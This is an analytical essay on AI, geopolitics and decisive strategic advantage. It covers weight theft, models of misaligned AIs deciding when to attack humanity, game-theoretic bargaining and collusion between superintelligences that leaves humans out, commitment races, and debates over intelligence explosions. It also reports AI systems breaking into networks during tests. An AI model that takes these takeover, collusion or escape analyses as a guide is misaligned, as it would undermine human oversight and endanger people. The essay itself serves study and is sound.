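Some companies also give capability away by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that Chinese developers often copied American open-weight releases. Chinese companies now publish strong open-weight models of their own, and a third country can download one that is a few months behind the frontier. Selling access spreads the benefits too. Grace points out that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage if its developer sold versions of it to many organisations with different goals.

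tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from American work. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They pay most attention to distillation, because its effect may be large and American companies could do something about it. Their main concern is whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down for the sake of safety. The answer matters for decisive advantage as well. A follower that relies on distillation will struggle to overtake the model it learns from, and it loses its teacher if the leader keeps its best systems secret. A government in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have every reason to do that.

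Theft is the fastest way for a follower to catch up. If capability doubled every month, a follower six months behind would have one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability, and stealing the leader's current weights could bring it nearly level at once. Staying level would be harder, because with fewer chips the follower would run fewer copies and its research would probably go more slowly. If its capability then doubled every two months while the leader's still doubled every month, the leader would be eight times as capable after six months, so the follower would need to keep stealing to keep up.

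Aschenbrenner takes this danger seriously. He thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could get into American laboratories very easily, and that China might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions with a stolen model. He therefore argues that the government has to protect a decisive American lead, and his demand for better security makes sense only if a close race is possible. He also wants the lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that its AI was under control, whereas a country two months ahead probably wouldn't take that risk.

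### Why a lead might not be enough

Research may instead get harder as it advances, in which case a follower that stays six months behind would gradually close the gap in capability. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. When the leader completes its first doubling, the follower has half its capability. After five years, the follower is still six months behind but has 91% of the leader's capability. Believers in an intelligence explosion and sceptics disagree mainly about whether AI research will behave like this or like the explosive example, and the size of any lead depends heavily on who is right.

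A state with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into a military lead. Rendall and colleagues mention procurement and production as possible brakes on economic change, and these would slow armies too. If a superintelligence designed an excellent submarine-hunting drone in a week but the fleet took three years to build, a rival six months behind would have its own design, or a stolen copy of the first, long before the fleet was ready. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robot factories, and that within a decade at most the leader's economy would dwarf those behind it. But a decade would give a rival plenty of time to respond to a lead of a few months. The case for a quick victory therefore relies on weapons that need no factories, above all cyberattacks.

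Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a broader objection in a contribution to Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with a better technology still does less research than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could take over the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superpower could. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would need only about a threefold rise to match everyone else combined, if their output stayed the same.

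Domination is also harder than destruction. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require being safe from both existing and future attacks. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not try to use them to rule the world, and Soviet espionage helped end its monopoly. Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether it could have succeeded. One thought a prompt attack on Soviet cities might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, so the American precedent is less reassuring if an AI makes the decision.

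Rivals can also use sabotage or even preventive war before the lead is complete, and they have more time to act the longer the leader takes to turn better AI into usable power. To win without a fight, a state would probably need a lead that grows too fast or too quietly for anyone to stop.

### One power or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a model of this contest between head start and response, in a draft paper about what they call the polarity problem. They consider AIs that seek power for themselves, but the reasoning carries over to states. The first AI needs an attack time, AT, to prepare a strike that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The second AI starts later by a lag, LT, and needs a defence time, DT, to protect itself. The first AI can win if

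AT < LT + DT.

The length of takeoff cancels out when it is the same for both sides. The speed that Bostrom emphasizes still matters in the model, because an AI that came out of takeoff more advanced would need less time to prepare an attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assign a probability distribution to each of the three times. In one example, the average lag is 60, the attack takes 6 and the defence takes 3, and a single power is almost certain to emerge. In another, the lag is 15, the attack takes 30 and the defence takes 3, and the probability of a single power is about 0.3%. The present American lead of perhaps four to nine months would be ample time for a cyberattack that took a week to prepare, but not for an arsenal that took three years to build, unless the defence took more than two years.

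Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, because an attacker needs to find only one software flaw that the defender has missed. They acknowledge that the defender may gain the advantage by investing enough to find nearly all the flaws, and a superintelligent defender might well manage that. The model also fits the United States and China poorly in one important way, since both built nuclear deterrents decades ago and neither starts without a defence.

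An AI that could win might still hold back. In the model, the leader usually attacks unless failure would be very damaging. It becomes more cautious if it isn't sure it is the leader, or if it has many rivals to defeat at once. AI capability is hard to measure, so a real leader could easily be unsure that it is ahead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several powers would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single one would leave humanity with a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas a large population would contain some friendly members that could protect human interests. This assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others', but systems that came from similar training methods might all fail in the same way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war among the AIs could kill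 humans as bystanders, and that a single power might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

In a more chaotic possibility, an AGI battle royale, several AIs fight early, before any is dominant. These AIs are misaligned, and each wants the whole world for a purpose incompatible with the others'. Waiting makes an AI stronger, but it also gives humans time to build more rivals. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of overpowering humanity today, that this chance doubles every year, and that it would then have to beat all the other AIs, with each equally likely to win. If the number of AIs starts at one and grows by 50% a year, waiting three years raises its overall chance from 1% to about 2.4%. If the number triples every year, waiting one year cuts the chance to about 0.7%, so the AI does best to attack immediately, even with only a 1% chance of success.

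The AIs that improve most slowly would therefore have the most reason to strike first, and most of their attacks would fail. These failures would give humans plenty of warning, and the remaining AIs might join forces against whichever one came closest to winning. Between hostile states, even failed attacks could be dangerous. A government hit by a rival's runaway AI might not believe the attack was unauthorized, and some officials might be tempted to help an AI that was plotting against the other side. The argument depends, though, on AIs that insist on taking everything, because an AI that would settle for a share has much less reason to hurry.

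## The case that superintelligences would bargain instead of fighting

Two hostile superintelligences of equal strength would still have a reason not to fight, because war destroys part of whatever they want. If both can foresee the damage, they should be able to find a way to divide what is at stake that leaves each better off than war would. Many people who take superintelligence seriously expect them to find one.

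### The bargaining range

Political scientists have long studied the human version of this problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when they know war is destructive and could agree on a less damaging settlement. He models war as a lottery in which both sides suffer losses whoever wins.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war and taking the whole prize, but whoever wins, A would lose 10 in the fighting and B would lose 15. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 75 leaves B with more than 25, so both should prefer it to war.

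This set of settlements is the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, the range for A's share runs from

p − cA to p + cB.

The range of deals that both sides would prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The two sides don't need to like each other or share any values to reach one.

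The result requires a prize that the rivals can divide, and some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, look indivisible. Fearon replies that rivals can take turns, pay compensation or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery might fight anyway, and Powell (2006) argues that wars over indivisible prizes are really caused by the rivals' inability to make binding promises.

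### How rational rivals lose it

The range disappears if the rivals disagree enough about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 80%, while B puts A's chance at 40%. A will now accept no less than 80 − 10 = 70, and B will give at most 40 + 15 = 55, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than their combined losses from fighting, which are 25 points here.

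Two perfectly rational rivals with the same information should reach the same estimate. Fearon therefore traces such disagreements to private information, which each side has about its own forces and plans and the other lacks. They could share this information, but a state that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and its rival knows this.

Private information can also make it reasonable to risk war. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 15 or 35. A can demand 75, which B will accept in either case, or 95, which B will accept only if its costs are high. If B refuses, they fight and A can expect 50. The bigger demand gets A more on average if A thinks there is more than a 56% chance that B's costs are high, so a perfectly rational A might accept up to a 44% risk of war. B can't deter A by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so even if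 they were high.

A commitment problem can cause a war between rivals who agree about all the facts. Suppose the 100 is a yearly income, the winner of a war keeps it for ten years, and A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% after the first year. If B fights now, it can expect 385, which is 40% of 1,000 minus the 15 it loses by fighting. If B waits, a war over the remaining nine years would be worth only 75 to it, so A will then offer it no more than that. Even if A gives up all of the first year's income, B ends up with 175, which is less than it can expect from fighting now.

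So B attacks, although both sides would have preferred a promise by A to pay 40 a year for ten years. That promise would give B 400 and A 600, and A can expect only 590 from the war. But A would have every reason to break it in the second year. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A, not a later attack.

This is the logic of preventive war. Fearon points out that one remedy is for the rising state to give away or limit the source of its new strength. In principle, a state could do this more easily with AI chips than with territory, but it would need to be very worried about an attack.

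An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first, but only 45% of the time if B did. A will hold back only if it gets at least 65 in peacetime, and B only if A gets at most 60, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but have no sheriff to stop either from shooting the other in the back. He doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every bargain, even in July 1914. Surprise cyberattacks between AIs might be a better example of such an advantage than any in his article.

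### What machines could do that governments can't

Superintelligences might escape both problems, because software can reveal its contents and limit its future behaviour in ways a government can't. Clifton and colleagues give the best account of how machines might avoid conflict, as well as reasons to expect it, which are discussed below.

If both sides can prove how strong they are, staying silent suggests weakness. The strongest kind of rival has a reason to show its strength, so any rival that stays silent must be weaker than that. The next strongest then has the same reason to disclose, and so on. This reasoning sometimes leads all rivals to reveal their strength.

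Disclosure fails when revealing a secret would destroy the advantage it gives. Suppose A expects to win because it has found a flaw in B's defences. If A describes the flaw, B will fix it. Clifton and colleagues suggest conditional disclosure, in which A reveals the secret only after B has bound itself not to use it. The AIs could also let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the originals need for a bargain, such as A's true chance of winning. DiGiovanni and Clifton have shown that rivals who can disclose conditionally and keep commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, that is, a stable outcome that wastes nothing.

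Once the AIs know the odds, they could hold a lottery instead of fighting. With the original numbers, A would have a 60% chance of getting the prize and B a 40% chance. Each side would be as likely to win as in a war, and together they would save 25. If they couldn't calculate the odds, they could run a detailed simulation of the war and agree in advance to accept the result. The simulation would also depend on disclosure, because it would need accurate information about both arsenals.

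Machines might even cooperate without an outside enforcer. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by defecting. Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other program would then defect. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

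The identical-code rule wouldn't help an American and a Chinese AI, which would have different code. More flexible programs can check whether a rival's program has the right structure, but real AI systems are huge collections of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. An AI can also deceive its rival by showing it one program and running another.

### The co-designed successor

Two AIs that don't trust each other's code could build a new AI together. Each would watch the construction, so neither would have to rely on the other's claims about the new system's goals. Both would then let the new AI replace them and enforce their agreement. Clifton and colleagues call this a value handshake.

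AI 2027, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo co-wrote in 2025, describes a possible successor system that would either pursue a compromise between the two sides' interests or always obey a treaty they had agreed on. Nobody can build such a system today, but anyone who could make a superintelligence follow a developer's specification could presumably make one follow a treaty.

Replacement is the dangerous part, because each side has to give up its old AI while the other might be cheating. Suppose one side defects when replacement is 30% complete. It would face the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, plus all of the other side's infrastructure. If the two sides started with 100 units of strength each, the defector would have 70 units against 130. Hidden data centres wouldn't help the defector for long, because the new AI would be bound to hunt for them, even on its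 own side.

The protection is weaker when the sides are unequal. Suppose the stronger side has 500 units of infrastructure and the weaker side has 100, which is roughly the American advantage in computing power over China, and that strength in a fight depends only on infrastructure. If the stronger side defects after transferring 30% of its systems, it still has 350 units against 250 for the weaker side and the successor combined. It loses its advantage only once it has transferred 40%. The stronger side could transfer first, since the weaker side would be no worse off if the stronger one defected early. The designers could also program the successor to act exactly as A would have acted if B never hands over its resources, and as B would have acted if A never does, so that neither side loses anything by transferring its own.

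In *AI 2027 response*, Gatlen doubts that any of this would be practical. If one AI is much more capable than the other, the weaker one can't tell whether the stronger has hidden something in the design. An AI's values may also be so mixed up with the rest of the system that neither side could extract them to put into a new system. Research on these problems would take time, during which human overseers might notice or somebody else might build a better AI.

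Gatlen also proposes an alternative, a lottery between the AIs. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of the stronger winning and a 10% chance of the weaker winning. A lottery that deletes the weaker with probability 80% and the stronger with probability 20% would double each one's chance of survival. But something would have to delete the loser, and Gatlen has no good answer for what that would be. The co-designed successor handles this problem better, because the enforcer gains strength as the originals lose it.

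### Reasons they might fight anyway

Clifton and colleagues accept that advanced AIs could be much better than people at disclosure and commitment, but think that they might still fight.

Their most practical worry is that early systems may be able to start a devastating war before they can design a trustworthy successor or examine a rival's inner workings. At that stage, they would be little better than humans at solving the problems Fearon describes. Even if they could build more transparent versions of themselves, the work might take so long that they fell behind a rival that spent its time on weapons. This is a serious objection to the optimistic view, because nothing about the race to superintelligence favours the abilities needed for cooperation. Governments are now funding better cyberattacks, while nobody has much reason to fund an AI that a foreign adversary can inspect.

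Limits on computing power may also restrict what AIs can disclose to each other, however intelligent they are. An AI's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that its rival could learn it only by simulating many possible crises, which would take a lot of computation. The rival would also need a way to verify that it was simulating the right system.

An AI that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to carry out a threat, so better ways to make binding commitments may lead to more threats before they make peace reliable.

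Some systems might want conflict. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI would lose nothing from war by its own standards, but milder preferences for conflict would still shrink the bargaining range. An AI might enjoy risk, care more about punishing a rival than about reaching a settlement, or be spiteful. Suppose that, in the original example, each side counts every unit its rival holds as half a unit lost. The range for A's share shrinks from 50–75 to about 58–67. If each side cares as much about its rival's loss as about its own gain, the range shrinks to a single point, 62.5.

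Training could produce spite by accident. If developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, they reward those that harm an opponent even when they also harm themselves. An AI might also copy human habits of conflict that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. And even a perfectly aligned AI could act spitefully if the government it serves cares mainly about its power relative to its rival's, as great powers often do.

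### Commitments that clash

Even if two AIs could disclose information and make commitments perfectly, one cause of war would remain, because they could bind themselves to incompatible demands before either knew what the other had done.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes why AIs might rush to make commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. An AI that chooses its actions purely by their consequences will give in to a credible commitment, so its rivals have a reason to commit first. An AI would do better to think for longer before committing, but it may lose if a rival commits while it is still thinking.

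The demands don't have to be greedy to cause a war. In the original example, suppose A thinks a fair deal divides the 25 saved by avoiding war equally, which gives A 62.5. B thinks a fair deal follows the odds of victory, which gives A 60. Both proposals are well inside the bargaining range, so each AI would do much better under either one than in a war. But if each has irrevocably bound itself to fight anyone who asks for more than its own idea of a fair share, they will lose 25 between them in a war over a difference of 2.5. In a similar example from Kokotajlo, two AIs use different formulas for fair bargaining from game theory, commit to punishing bullies, and find when they meet that each counts the other as a bully.

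The natural objection is that a superintelligence would see this coming. Kokotajlo answers that the AIs might make their commitments while they are still fairly stupid, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to commit before thinking. He doesn't think disaster is the default outcome, and he ends *The Commitment Races problem* unsure whether the problem is big.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025, tries to remove the danger by making the punishments smaller. Suppose two AIs each commit to taking 51% of a pie and to destroying a little of the other's share in proportion to any shortfall in their own. After the punishments, each ends up with 47%, so only 6% of the pie is wasted. Within days, the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in another part of the argument. It may make sense to give in to a rival that committed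 before it could know how anyone would respond. If so, AIs would again have a reason to commit blindly.

Yudkowsky has suggested a rule for rivals with different ideas of fairness, and Clifton and colleagues list it among the promising approaches. An AI should sometimes accept an offer that it considers unfair, but only often enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. In the example above, B keeps 40 if A accepts its offer, 37.5 under the deal that A considers fair, and 25 if they fight. If A accepts B's offer five times out of six, B can expect 37.5, the same as under A's deal. If A accepts slightly less often than that, B does better by offering A's deal. The chance of war when B makes its own offer anyway is then about 17%, which is still a serious risk but much lower than if both sides had committed rigidly to their own terms, which would make war certain.

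### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the rules of a conflict that leaves every side at least as well off, however the conflict would otherwise have gone. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of replacing a war with a lottery, which avoids the losses from fighting without worsening anyone's odds.

The method is useful when the players disagree about what would happen without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how it works in a version of Chicken. They replace the game with one that has the same structure but better payoffs, listed here with player 1's first.

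| Choices | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old payoff plus 2.5. This keeps the incentives the same, so the players should make the same choices as before and expect the same choices from each other. Nobody does worse in any row. A player who is sure the other will swerve expects 5 in both games and has no reason to object to the new one. The same player would reject a coin toss to decide who swerves, because that is worth only 3 on average.

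In the new game, the players first commit to rules that turn their written choices into real actions. Each then writes "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices at the same time. If both wrote "dare", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2. In the other cases, player 2 makes a concession it would never normally choose, and player 1 compensates it. Two AIs with incompatible demands could use a similar arrangement and fight only five times out of twelve.

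Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. An AI's owners give it an extra goal, such as preventing a rival from simulating clouds, and make it care about this goal exactly as much as about something that matters to them. A rival should then be equally willing to threaten either goal. If it threatens the surrogate goal and the AI refuses to give in, the rival carries out its threat by simulating clouds, which does no harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that the owners could make the AI slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal, so that the rival prefers to threaten the surrogate. The scheme also needs credible disclosure, because the rival has to believe that the AI cares about the surrogate goal.

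The players might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate their partial answer with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, a third is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, there is no meeting. They can avoid this by submitting programs that renegotiate when their first choices clash and settle on the third slot.

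DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least this far. In general, "this far" means the player's lowest payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing, which is 1 here. The main assumption is that nobody expects a rival to punish a willingness to renegotiate. The proof also relies on programs that can read each other perfectly, so it better describes what mature superintelligences might do than what the first ones could do.

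### Whom the settlement would serve

A deal between AIs would serve whatever goals the AIs have. If each is aligned with its own government, the two governments would share the benefits and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a similar arrangement for less advanced AI. States would build AI agents that follow orders unless an order would breach a chosen treaty, which would make the states' promises more believable.

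If the AIs are misaligned, peace between them may be worse for people than a stalemate. In AI 2027, two governments celebrate a treaty whose real terms serve only their AIs. Each government had relied on its AI to outwit the other side's, but the AIs had more to gain from a deal with each other.

Yudkowsky expects that many superintelligences with different goals, sharing a world with humanity, would normally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. They could reason about each other's code and make commitments based on what they found. Humans can't read a superintelligence's code well enough to take part, so people who hoped to stay safe by playing one AI off against another would face AIs that acted like a single opponent.

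In this argument, AIs cooperate to further their own goals, not out of kindness. An AI whose only goal is more paperclips will cooperate with a rival if that gets it more paperclips. It will keep a bargain with humans for the same reason, so humans have to offer it something it can't take by force.

In the bargaining model, much depends on timing. An AI with a 99% chance of defeating humanity, at a cost of 1% of the prize, won't accept a share below 98%. An AI with a 60% chance and a cost of 20% would accept anything above 40%. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a similar argument, that an AI strong enough to try to seize power but unsure of success might cooperate if people gave it the option. Peter Salib, the law professor who wrote with Goldstein on nuclear deterrence, adds that an AI with no cooperative option has only uncooperative ones. *What happens when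 superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project, has a misaligned AI weigh such a deal against a takeover.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is pessimistic about such bargains between humans and an AI, even if the two sides are roughly equal in power. Hidden strength and shifting power would hinder bargaining, as they do between states, and people would struggle to interpret the AI's reasoning. The two sides may also lack focal points, the obvious shared limits that help enemies restrain a war. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, for example, but an AI may not have any. Two AIs would have more in common, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view that they would bargain more easily with each other than with humans.

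However, collusion between AIs faces the same obstacles as peace between them. Early systems that can't inspect each other or build a trustworthy successor would struggle to keep a secret pact, particularly if their governments controlled the communication between them. Each might expect the other to betray the plot in exchange for better treatment. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore much more convincing for mature superintelligences than for the systems that would come first. The optimists' case for peace has the same weakness, and counting on AIs to make peace while assuming that they couldn't conspire would be inconsistent.

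The settlement could also include people if one of the AIs were aligned with them. An aligned AI bargaining with one that wanted paperclips would insist on a share for humans, which the successor would have to honour. The size of the share would depend on how well the aligned AI could have done in a war. Some of Yudkowsky's critics add that even misaligned AIs might leave people perhaps a millionth of their resources if they cared slightly about humans. If an AI controlled the solar system, that could be enough to keep everyone alive, but humanity would have no means of enforcing this charity.

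## The case that no such contest will arise

The arguments so far are mostly based on the idea that intelligence is a kind of strength, so the smartest systems end up deciding what happens between states. Some researchers reject this picture of AI and doubt that anyone will soon build a system like those in the scenario, or that governments would lose control of their armies to one if someone did.

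### Capability and power

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, and expect it to transform society over decades, with people in charge throughout. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

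Narayanan and Kapoor base their main argument on a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have become vastly more powerful over the past few thousand years because they built tools and institutions, not because their brains improved. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they think an AI should be compared with people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent. An AI might write a flawless plan for destroying an enemy's submarines, but it could not act on the plan without ships, money or access to a network.

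Institutions usually adopt new technology slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then users and organisations have to change how they work, often after a change in the law. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Smarter AI doesn't remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the AI. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence.

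They also think that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The methods come from ordinary engineering and computer security. For instance, operators give a system only the access its task requires and monitor what it does.

This is a sensible account of hospitals and banks, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of the essay as a separate area of concern. One of their points suggests that armies may be different. They reject the idea that a person should approve every decision an AI makes, because either the reviewer ends up approving decisions without checking them or the company loses to a competitor that skips the review. A regulator can require companies to keep the review, but nobody can enforce such a rule on hostile states.

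Events in 2026 count against the claim that control is easy. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that stricter ordinary precautions would have prevented this, and they may be right. But these companies know more about AI than any defence ministry does, so ministries may also fail to take such precautions.

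People can also keep formal control without making the decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most big decisions about running a company. If generals on both sides of a war deferred to AI in the same way, the war would be hard to distinguish from one between AI systems.

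Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Enormous amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they think good forecasting teams already get close to the limit that chance imposes. If they are right, a superintelligence would be little better than a good intelligence agency at guessing what an enemy will do. Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027, replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasters anywhere near the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the ability comes from training and tools, not from biology.

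Even if they are right about forecasting, much of a war between AIs would consist of other work. Searching software for flaws, for example, looks more like chess than like forecasting, because a machine can try millions of possibilities and immediately check whether each one works.

### What changed by November 2026

The 2025 guide included a footnote saying that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. By July 2026 this qualification had become prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement makes the future unlike the past.

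In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study both AI progress and the obstacles to its use (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The original essay already compared AI to electricity, so this is a smaller change than it sounds. The larger change concerns automated AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed in 2025. Measuring progress towards it is now one of the organisation's main tasks.

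The three researchers still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. But they now want people to work on removing each bottleneck, for example by speeding up clinical trials that delay new drugs. Defence ministries can try to speed up weapons testing and procurement too, and a government that feared a rival would have a strong reason to. Because people can remove these bottlenecks, they give less assurance against war than natural limits would.

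The researchers also report a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Mathematics in 2026 illustrates the progress on checkable tasks. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI to leave human performance far behind in relatively few tasks, so mathematics is a substantial addition to them. The evidence on open-ended tasks includes a test in which experts rejected two papers by AI agents, which Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

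In war, an AI's success at breaking into a network can be checked immediately, but there is no way to check in advance whether a blockade will make an enemy back down. If AI remains much better at tasks with checkable results, military AI could be superhuman at attacking but mediocre at judging what an attack will lead to. Such systems would be very different from two superintelligences calmly weighing their chances, and may be more dangerous.

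AI's effects on work have come more slowly than the proofs. Thompson, who admires the original essay, notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs once looked easy to automate. He also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI cannot yet fully perform any job that existed in 2022.

This evidence supports the claim about slow adoption, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026, argues that a technology's effects can be gradual at first and still become unprecedented. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it, and AI already does a growing share of that research. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies while most other workplaces have hardly changed.

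### Can AI research run away?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI could reach human-level intelligence, but disputes the claim that self-improving AI would then accelerate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth isn't enough. For example, world population once grew so fast that a model published in 1960 predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

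Growth often slows because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same spending produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put more people and money into research while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception.

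*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, shows how severely diminishing returns could limit self-improvement. If an AI's first redesign adds half its original intelligence, the next adds a quarter, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the AI can improve itself for ever without quite doubling its original intelligence.

The usual reply is that AI research differs from drug research in an important way. A better drug doesn't produce more chemists, but a more efficient AI lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics. Let A be the efficiency of AI, and suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Then

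rate of improvement = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that β is above zero, but AI research would still accelerate if λ were larger than β.

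The model could understate progress if AI became more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, because it only accounts for a company gaining more researchers of the same quality. It can also overstate progress, because it assumes that each improvement feeds into the next without delay. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time between one AI and its improved successor shrinks rapidly towards zero. In practice something would probably stop it from shrinking, such as the time needed to train and test a new AI.

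Growth can be enormous without approaching infinity. If each new generation of AI takes three months, and four successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, capability grows 1,024-fold in a year, even though each generation takes as long as the one before.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is similar. A forum summary of the paper concludes that even one bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, since no algorithm can run faster than its slowest part. "Halt" seems too strong. Kirgis and colleagues make the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up part of a task speeds up the whole. If AI does 80% of research a hundred times faster and the rest proceeds at the old speed, research as a whole goes 4.8 times faster. If AI does 99% of it a hundred times faster, the whole goes about 50 times faster. The overall speed-up therefore depends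 heavily on how much of the work AI can't speed up, and on how long that remains true.

The evidence has changed since sceptics first made these arguments. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reported that every attempt at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two rounds, and that no system had kept improving without people. No system has yet taken over the whole process of improvement, but companies now use AI agents productively to make their AI systems more efficient, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

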